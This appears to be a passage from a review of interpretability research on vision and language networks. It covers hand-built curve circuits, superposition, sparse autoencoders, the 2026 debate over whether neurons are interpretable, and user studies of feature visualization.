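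### Writing the weights by hand

The strongest test of the curve circuit was to build it from scratch. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial units across five layers. He wrote it from the researchers' understanding of the circuit, without copying the learned weights. The artificial network starts with edge detectors, combines them into detectors for lines and early curves, and combines those into full curve detectors.

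The real circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but most of the weights are rotated versions of others. This symmetry reduces what someone has to understand by a factor of about 50. In *Curve Circuits*, the artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much like the real ones.

This is better evidence than a plausible description of a weight diagram, because a description can leave out an essential step without anyone noticing. If the researchers had been wrong about how early curves combine, the artificial units would probably have fired for the wrong shapes. The result also shows that the features they named are enough to build a working curve detector.

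The similarity between the artificial and real detectors' responses doesn't show that the description covers everything the real circuit does. The artificial detectors were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so some of the weights that the description leaves out probably help the real units work on photographs. Two circuits can also respond similarly for different reasons, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this particular algorithm still comes from reading its learned weights.

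### Predicting the effect of an edit

Olah and his co-authors call accounts of circuits falsifiable because edits to the weights can prove them wrong. If the account of the dog circuit is right, removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks should mainly affect how the network classifies animals that face right. Olah reports that when the team removed it, the network misclassified those animals.

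This prediction is useful because it specifies which way the affected animals face. Removing almost any important unit from a classifier will cause errors, but damage to a general dog detector should affect left-facing and right-facing dogs about equally. To judge how specific the effect is, one would also need to measure the change in error rates for left-facing animals.

If this account of the circuit is correct, setting the inhibitory weights between the two pathways to zero, while leaving every unit in place, should make left-facing units respond more to right-facing heads. This edit would test the proposed role of the inhibition, which removing a whole unit does not do.

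### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

In 2020, Olah and his co-authors called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors in several convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places.

The researchers proposed a strict test of universality: identify the same features in several layers of different networks, then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them. Finding units that fire on the same photographs isn't enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same images.

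*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closer to this standard. It factored the weights of the corresponding detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, one of the two main patterns responded to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and their spatial weights were nearly mirror images. The researchers had worried that InceptionV1's bottleneck might have produced such clean patterns, but the other networks gave similar ones without it. They chose to extract two patterns, so finding two means little, but the method didn't require one to be fine and the other coarse.

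*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since found curve detectors outside convolutional networks, in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each responded consistently to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. This supports universality for features more than for circuits. Transformers use attention to move information between patches, so these detectors can't depend on the same 5-by-5 grids of weights as the ones in InceptionV1.

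Two networks may have different detectors even when their underlying representations are similar. High-low frequency detectors in different networks respond most strongly to slightly different orientations, though each network's family covers the full circle. If curve units are fragments of one continuous representation, as Fel and colleagues argue, two networks could divide the same circle in different places, and matching them unit by unit would underestimate how similar they are.

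Universality largely determines how useful a detailed study of one network can be. If it holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks, and much of their work would become obsolete when those networks were replaced. So far, the evidence for universality is much better for simple features in early layers than for features such as dog heads.

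### Small weights, chosen examples and labour

Circuit diagrams normally show only the largest weights. Each unit also has a long tail of small weights, and Voss and her co-authors say they don't know how much of the explanation those contain. If every input has an activation of 1, a thousand inputs with weights of 0.01 contribute as much in total as ten inputs with weights of 1. The contributions from small weights may partly cancel out, but a diagram that omits those weights can't show whether they do.

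Experiments that remove weights give mixed evidence about how much the small ones matter. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided the weights of image classifiers into ten bands by size, removed the neurons in one band at a time, and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, removing the top band reduced the accuracy of two residual networks to about 10%, which is chance. Retraining restored accuracy after the removal of any band except the top one. This suggests that large weights are hard to replace, but the small ones may also have mattered in the original network, since retraining could have shifted their function to other weights.

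A large weight can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer network that predicts the next piece of text. The paper computed virtual weights, which are products of weight matrices that connect one interpretable part of the network directly to another. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

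Such interference weights arise because many features must share a few dimensions, so a connection that helps one pair of features creates accidental connections between others. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a real part of the network's computation, but it makes the predictions slightly worse. Someone who assumed that every large weight serves a purpose would wrongly assign this one a function.

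Turner and his co-authors then removed the virtual weights that had the least effect on the network's output. Removing 70% of them increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked much less well. But the network has about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times its original number of parameters, so the remaining 30% is roughly 100 million. Ignoring unimportant weights is therefore not enough to make even this tiny network readable.

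Voss and her co-authors hoped that networks whose weights are mostly zero would avoid the problem. Researchers have since trained such networks and found small, readable circuits in them. But Turner and his co-authors cite a replication by Drori, which found that these circuits can misrepresent what the network computes.

Another weakness is the choice of examples. Researchers usually start from a feature or behaviour they can already describe, then look for the weights that produce it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that such work cannot give a global account of what a network contains. Successful circuits show that some parts of a network are understandable, but they provide little evidence about what fraction is. The paper instead examines single weights without first choosing a behaviour, so it includes weights that belong to no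 named circuit.

This selection is hard to avoid because analysing circuits takes so much labour. In his talk on circuits, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He added that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. Automation can help with part of the work. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) presents a method that removes the filters that matter least to a chosen feature and can draw the remaining circuit automatically. Someone still has to interpret the diagram, and the pruning method affects what it shows.

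### Tracing circuits for one prompt

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on language models shifted from describing a circuit for all inputs to tracing the computation behind a model's response to a particular prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their main reason for this change was to avoid interference weights.

The method replaces some of the network's layers with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a layer while using only a few active features at a time. It then holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for the prompt. What remains is linear as long as the same features stay active, so each connection has a simple attribution:

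attribution = activation of the earlier feature × virtual weight

A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes zero, however large its virtual weight. The graph therefore omits many accidental connections, but also some that matter on other prompts. In the example with three inputs, a graph for the matching curve would leave out the detector for the opposite curve.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to an image generator. They inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, regardless of whether a later intervention succeeded. For ten of the experiments, annotators judged the altered images without knowing which was which. These precautions make the selected examples more convincing, but each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step of generating one image.

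Other researchers are trying to recover general explanations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) scores a connection by multiplying how well one component's output aligns with another's input by how strongly the two are active together on average. If two components align perfectly but are never active on the same text, the score is zero. The score describes the network across many inputs, but it still depends on the text used for the average.

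*Circuit Insights* presents WeightLens, which describes features in language models from the weights alone, without a dataset or another model to write the explanations. It matched or exceeded existing methods on features that do not depend on the surrounding text. For features that do, the researchers use a separate method that also analyses activations.

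## What if a neuron responds to several unrelated things?

To interpret a weight, a researcher needs to name the two units it connects, but some units have no single good name. The best-known example is unit 4e:55, in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and describe them as a major challenge for the Circuits program.

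One synthesized image can easily hide a neuron's other responses, because it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly. Maximizing the channel's average activation over the whole image may not help, even though the image has room for several patterns. If cat faces activate the channel more than car fronts do, replacing a car front with a cat face still raises the average, so the best image contains only cat faces.

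When the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* added its diversity term, the images for this unit showed two kinds of animal face and car bodies. Olah and colleagues recognized a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in such images. They concluded that the unit does not respond to something subtle that cats and cars share. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, has since rejected this conclusion.

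Polysemantic units also make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings. The network may use only one of these, such as the connection from car fronts to whole cars, but all 25 share the same weight. Adding a third such unit to the chain gives 125 combinations.

A network can use a polysemantic unit by combining it with others. Suppose unit u activates at 1 for a cat face or a car front, and unit c activates at 1 for cat faces only. A later unit that computes max(0, u − c) then responds to car fronts alone. Someone who read only the weight from u would expect the later unit to respond to cat faces too.

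### Many appearances, one meaning

Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and polysemantic only if those cases are unrelated. InceptionV1's dog-head unit responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which look different but are obviously related, so it is multifaceted but not polysemantic.

In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune developed multifaceted feature visualization to show separately the different things a neuron responds to. Their example was a classifier's output for "grocery store", which has to respond to both storefronts and rows of produce. The method started a new search from each cluster of similar photographs and so produced different pictures for storefronts and produce. We know from the training labels that these two belong together, but units inside the network have no labels, so a person has to judge whether the things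 they respond to are related.

Whether a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things can depend on what the viewer knows. In 2021, Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. One of them fires for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. For each unit, they made several images, each steered toward a theme such as faces or text. A viewer who had never heard of Spider-Man would see an arachnid, some letters and a man in a red suit, and would probably call the unit polysemantic.

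Looking at how the network uses such a unit makes the question less subjective. Another CLIP unit responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When Goh and colleagues wrote dollar signs across a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank, so the rest of the network seems to treat written dollar signs much like a piggy bank.

### Superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit fires for several unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by spreading each feature over several units.

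For example, four units can store six features if each feature activates a different pair of units. Say a poodle activates units 1 and 2, a husky units 3 and 4, and a car units 1 and 3, each with an activation of 1. The other three pairs store three more features. Every unit then responds to three unrelated things, but a later unit can still recover the car by computing

car = max(0, u₁ + u₃ − u₂ − u₄)

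This gives 2 for a car and 0 for each of the other five features. But if a poodle and a husky appear together, all four units have an activation of 1, and the corresponding formula gives 0 for every feature. The scheme therefore works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together. Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

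Olah and colleagues based the idea on a circuit in InceptionV1, where layer mixed4c has a car unit that responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly seem to detect dogs. The network already had a pure car unit, so it can't be mixing the two because it is unable to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as they don't appear together.

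But a polysemantic unit alone is not evidence of superposition. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemanticity can arise. The simplest is that features may not line up with units. Suppose a layer has two units whose values can be negative, and cats correspond to the direction (1, 1) and cars to (1, −1). Each unit responds to both cats and cars, although the layer has no more features than units.

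### Single units and random directions

If features generally don't line up with units, a single unit should be no easier to interpret than a random direction, meaning a combination of units with randomly chosen weights. Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2013, Szegedy and co-authors looked at the images that most activated random directions and found them as coherent as those for single units. In 2017, *Network Dissection* instead counted matches with known visual concepts, and found fewer after replacing a layer's units with random directions. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units.

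The ReLU is a reason to expect individual units to have some advantage over arbitrary combinations of units. It acts on each unit separately, so a network can set one unit's output to zero without affecting the others, but it can't do this directly for an arbitrary combination.

Coherent top images are also fairly weak evidence that a direction has one meaning. Suppose a direction gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 units, with activations measured in standard deviations. A curve detector that fires 24 standard deviations above its average, as unit 3b:379 did for some drawings, adds 2.4 to the total. If the other 99 units vary independently, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of only about 1. Unless other units reach similar extremes, the top images will mostly show curves, even though 99% of the weight is on other units. This may partly explain why judging top images by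 eye gave a more favourable result for random directions than counting matches did.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for useful directions instead of choosing them at random. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction in the layer. Training chooses the directions, the encoder weights eᵢ and the constants so as to minimize

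‖h − b − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations, so most features stay at zero on any given input. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a worse reconstruction.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as each input had activations. Gorton used drawn curves, as in the original study, to identify features that fill gaps in the known family of curve detectors. Other features closely matched the known units.

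Several units also split into simpler parts. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorize one unit in the layer conv2d1. It split into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and complex edge patterns. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly when one side was fur split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The autoencoder split one of the layer's "double curve" units into two ordinary curve detectors and another double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that this last feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature's highest activation fell, while those of the two ordinary curve features increased.

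But the penalty favors such splits even when the network has no separate features. Suppose a left curve activates units A and U, a right curve activates B and U, and all activations are 1. A dictionary with one direction for A alone and another for U alone needs two active features for a left curve, and their activations add up to 2. A single direction that covers both A and U needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with one feature for left curves and one for right curves, each including U. The same would be true if U detected something that both images had in common, such as fur on a dog and a cat. The split of the double-curve unit suggests that the network treats the two curves separately, but showing this would require looking at how later layers use them.

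If the layer represents orientation as one continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue, an autoencoder can divide the loop into any number of detectors, so the number of new curve detectors may depend on the autoencoder. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count.

The curve detectors that Kim, Kim and colleagues found in a vision transformer also came from sparse autoencoders. The group analysed about 6,600 features across all layers. The features progressed from simple patterns to objects and other meaningful categories, and some were specialized for positions in the image.

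### Making images for features instead of units

Activation maximization works the same way for a sparse-autoencoder feature as for a unit, except that the target is fᵢ and backpropagation runs through the encoder before continuing through the network to the pixels. Gorton made such images with the Lucent library, but first had to correct its copy of InceptionV1. The copy handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

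Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on ResNet-18's last layer before classification, using ten ImageNet categories. For a feature associated with golf balls, the search started from noise and produced first circles, then objects with the texture of a golf ball. This is a fairly easy case, because the network was trained to separate golf balls from the nine other categories in the next step.

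A feature that Flovik labels "tower" fires for two seemingly unrelated categories, churches and petrol pumps. The images that activate it most strongly contain tower-like structures, including old, column-shaped pumps. When Flovik edited the weights to suppress the feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, perhaps because the network can also recognize churches by steeples and stained glass. So a feature with one plausible meaning can matter much more for recognizing some categories than others.

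In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained on microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of people with and without Parkinson's disease. Some of its units fired for both mitochondria and lysosomes, which are different structures inside cells. A sparse autoencoder gave more specific features. When the researchers checked these features with activation maximization, the synthesized images showed recognizable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

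To make the features easier to interpret, Park and colleagues chose a strong penalty that left about three active at a time, but the resulting autoencoder failed to reproduce 72% of the variance in the activations. A simple classifier trained on its features was still 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the original activations, so the features kept most of what distinguishes the disease groups. Even if the image for each feature is accurate, the images together may give a very incomplete account of the network.

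### The 2026 return to single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He and Olah found the car circuit in 2019, and he now writes that no later unit reads the combination of dog units in which the car was supposedly stored. In the four-unit example, by his account, the network never computes u₁ + u₃ − u₂ − u₄. He also knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

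Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report about the essay. This would make it a multifaceted unit with one meaning, which Olah and colleagues had explicitly ruled out. Images of whole cat faces and car fronts can't easily show whether he is right, because a shared shape would appear in both and viewers would still describe them as cats and cars.

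The essay attributes much of the remaining mixing to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually extends to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

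Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's units were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. This is good evidence that the original architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting its units. It doesn't establish what those units detect, because the retrained network has different weights.

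The essay's most quoted estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In the feed-forward layers of such models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Counting poles separately makes the figure higher than it would be for whole neurons. If the two poles were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and people might disagree about whether these are the same subject. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the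 percentage as a rough guide.

By contrast, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the difference between the results doesn't show how much more interpretable the networks themselves have become.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

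Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons contribute to its output. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A positive activation adds a multiple of w, and a negative one adds a multiple of −w. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into concepts and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

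One of their examples shows how this differs from the usual definition of polysemanticity. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has one simple effect on the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

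The 1% figure therefore doesn't contradict the observation that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It is about individual contributions, while Cammarata's 90% is about the poles of neurons, so neither figure can directly confirm the other. Translating into concepts may also miss an effect that has no simple description.

In the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues traced both which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then sorted these patterns into groups called modes. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

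They also found that few neurons matter at a time. This model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each piece of text. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining one prediction therefore requires examining more neurons in a larger model.

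Sparsity also doesn't rule out superposition. If a layer of 4,096 units stored a different feature in each pair of units, each feature would leave 4,094 units inactive, yet every unit would respond to 4,095 features.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders more directly and found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. This weakens one of the main practical reasons for training an autoencoder, since neurons are already part of the model and need no approximation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were also useful for some practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

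Superposition may occur in only some parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the running total but not in the feed-forward neurons, because the running total needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This fits what Ghiasi and colleagues found in vision transformers, where the wide feed-forward layers gave readable images but the narrower queries, keys and values did not.

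Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have one main function, because knowing what each neuron does is only a small part of knowing how billions of weights work together.

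### What would decide between the two views?

The dispute over 4e:55 should be relatively easy to settle, since 4e:55 is a single unit in a public network. If the unit responds to a V shape, a drawn V should activate it without any cat or car in the image. Removing the V from a photograph of a car should lower the activation even if the rest of the car's front stays the same. The V shape should also explain the unit's response to cat legs.

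One could test the car circuit by subtracting the car feature from the dog units' activations and measuring how well the network still recognizes cars. Accuracy should fall if later layers recover the car feature from those units, and should hardly change if Cammarata is right that they don't.

If recursive generalization is the right explanation, copies of the network saved during training should show a neuron responding to the intermediate pattern, such as "diy", before it responds to the distant one. If unrelated responses regularly appeared without an intermediate pattern, superposition would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to specify the intermediate pattern in advance, because almost any two things have something in common.

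For language models, both sides would need to judge the same randomly chosen neurons, over the same range of activations and by the same rule for what counts as one job. The raters should also judge sparse-autoencoder features and random directions without knowing which is which. If the rule is so lenient that most random directions count as having one main job, most neurons will too. Tigges and colleagues do include random directions as a baseline.

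## Do the images help people predict what a neuron will do?

People can test an explanation of a neuron without agreeing on whether the neuron has one function or several. If someone who has studied a synthesized image can tell which of two new photographs will activate the neuron more, they have learned something about it. Researchers in Tübingen ran three large experiments of this kind, and other groups have since adapted the tests for newer visualization methods.

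### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs and had to pick the one that activated a certain channel very strongly. The other activated it very weakly. The participant also saw nine reference images of what activates the channel strongly and nine of what activates it weakly. Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

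In some trials the references were synthesized images, made with the 2017 recipe and its diversity term. In others they were dataset examples, which the researchers had intended only as a simple baseline. Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels from nine layers. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% of the time with dataset examples. Without references they did little better than chance. With dataset examples they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthesized images, and were more often highly confident when they were right.

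A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| References | Synthesized images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is

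k + (1 − k)/2

so k is twice the share minus 1. By this estimate, people in the first experiment knew the answer 64% of the time with synthesized images and 84% of the time with dataset examples. With a single synthesized image the figure is only about 30%, compared with 46% for a single photograph. Publications often print one picture per unit, so their readers may learn less than the 82% suggests.

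Experience made no significant difference. Participants did slightly better on channels the researchers had picked by hand as easy to interpret than on random ones, but this difference was not significant either. There were only nine such channels, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthesized images were. Average ratings were close to neutral, and a few participants called the images exhausting to understand.

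Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, the strong test image always came from about the top 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. They therefore regard the scores as an upper bound on how much the images help.

The synthesized images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, which may have put them at a disadvantage. To make the two more comparable, the researchers tried stopping the search once an image reached the activation of a typical strongly activating photograph, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful. So it is hard to make images that are useful to people with this method without such high activation.

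### Recognizing the scenery

The dataset examples came from the same collection as the test photographs, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of what makes a channel fire. If the huskies in both sets stand in snow, for example, someone who wrongly concludes that a husky channel detects snow will still pick the right test photograph. A synthesized image that showed only the dog would describe the channel better but give people one less clue.

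Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images, so the test should use natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization had claimed it shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because it doesn't rely on real photographs. If so, it should also have helped people predict how units respond to photographs.

This result is good evidence against the claim that synthesized images are the better guide to a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs. It is weaker evidence about which images better help people predict what the unit will do when the usual scenery is missing, such as when a husky is on a beach. The experiment included no drawings, edited photographs or images from another collection, so it could not measure how well either kind of reference image prepares people for unfamiliar inputs.

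### Covering part of a photograph

In an occlusion experiment published in 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different area. The patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, and had the average colour of the area it covered. In one copy, the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Using the same photograph for both answers removed most of the help that participants could get from the scenery.

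This tests the claim that synthesized images isolate causes, because someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when a patch covers it. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a synthesized image full of eyes would suggest that covering the eyes will reduce the response most. Photographs of whole dogs would not suggest this. If the claim is right, people who see the synthesized images should predict the patch's effect better than people who see only photographs.

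In total, 323 crowdworkers took part, along with two of the researchers, who served as experts. The main comparison used five groups of 50 crowdworkers who had passed checks on their attention. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

- nine synthesized images
- nine dataset examples
- five dataset examples and four synthesized images
- nine dataset examples, blurred everywhere except in the most important area
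- no references

The group with synthesized images was right about 67% of the time, and the other three groups with references scored 66% to 67%. The group without references scored 60% and was the only one that differed significantly from the others. The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

People can do fairly well in this task without knowing anything about the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would give about 63% accuracy, as would always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. With the synthesized images, people were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than that.

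The advantage that the causal argument predicts did not appear, but the large advantage of dataset examples also disappeared. Dataset examples did better again when the team repeated the two-photograph task with crowdworkers, so the move from a laboratory to crowdworkers doesn't explain why their advantage disappeared. Some of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from matching scenery, which doesn't help when both choices show the same scene.

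Another possible reason is that the occlusion task is not very sensitive. People who saw the blurred photographs did no better than the other groups, even though the blurring strongly indicated which area mattered. If such a strong hint makes no measurable difference, the task could also miss a real difference between synthesized images and photographs. The patch can also cover a dog's eyes and muzzle together, so the task can show whether people know that the head matters more than the grass, but hardly whether they know which part of the head matters.

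Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference. People did clearly worse than chance on one channel, while a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black was fairly easy. Trials also tended to be easier when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. People who saw the same synthesized images often disagreed, and they did so more than people who saw dataset examples. The researchers suggest that people use natural images more consistently because such images are more familiar.

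### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, which was already several years old. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine classifiers, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units and may have less need for superposition, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of people.

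The team collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit with each kind of reference. With dataset examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they were no more accurate on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1. Their accuracy was slightly lower for ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers. The team tried synthesized images on seven networks, and the images helped less than dataset examples on all seven. Synthesized images also tended to help less for more accurate classifiers.

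The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, by keeping the same reference images but choosing test photographs with less extreme activations. When the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top, accuracy with synthesized images fell close to chance. Accuracy with dataset examples also dropped sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the team did not test synthesized images.

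The 99th percentile is still a strong response by most standards, since only about 12,000 of 1.2 million photographs activate the unit more strongly. But the reference images come from the extreme end of the range, and what people learned from them did not carry over even to photographs at the 99th percentile. The units that were easiest with extreme photographs were not reliably the easiest with these, so a high score in the easy version of the test doesn't identify the units that people understand well in general.

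The harder version would be unfair if moderate and extreme activations came from different kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unlikely, because the activations of 15 randomly chosen units formed a single smooth peak rather than several. But those units belonged to InceptionV1, which was not one of the two networks in the harder version, and a mixture of different kinds of image can also produce a smooth distribution. Suppose a unit responds to equally many images of cats and cars, and both sets of activations follow exponential distributions, with an average of 2 for cats and 1 for cars. The combined distribution is a single smoothly declining curve. Yet cats outnumber cars by about 74 to 1 at an activation of 10, and by only about 1.4 to 1 at an activation of 2. Reference images with the highest activations would therefore show almost nothing but cats, while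 the moderately activating image people had to identify would often be a car.

If this happens often, accuracy drops more because the references cover only part of what the unit does than because people misunderstand them. Either cause makes the references equally bad for predicting activations.

People also had trouble telling when they understood a unit. Confident answers were more accurate than hesitant ones for almost all the networks when people saw dataset examples, but for at most two when they saw synthesized images. Researchers who find a synthesized image convincing therefore can't treat their confidence as a sign that their interpretation is right.

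### Are the method or the units to blame?

One defence of synthesized images is that the recipe suited only one network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had developed it on InceptionV1, and the 2023 study confirms that its settings don't transfer well. The best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. The team therefore used a program to set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, so as to find the most diverse set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They left the rest of the recipe unchanged. They didn't make images for vision transformers because they considered no existing method justified.

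Poor settings may explain some of the low scores for newer networks, but they can't explain the results of the first two experiments, which used the network the recipe was developed for.

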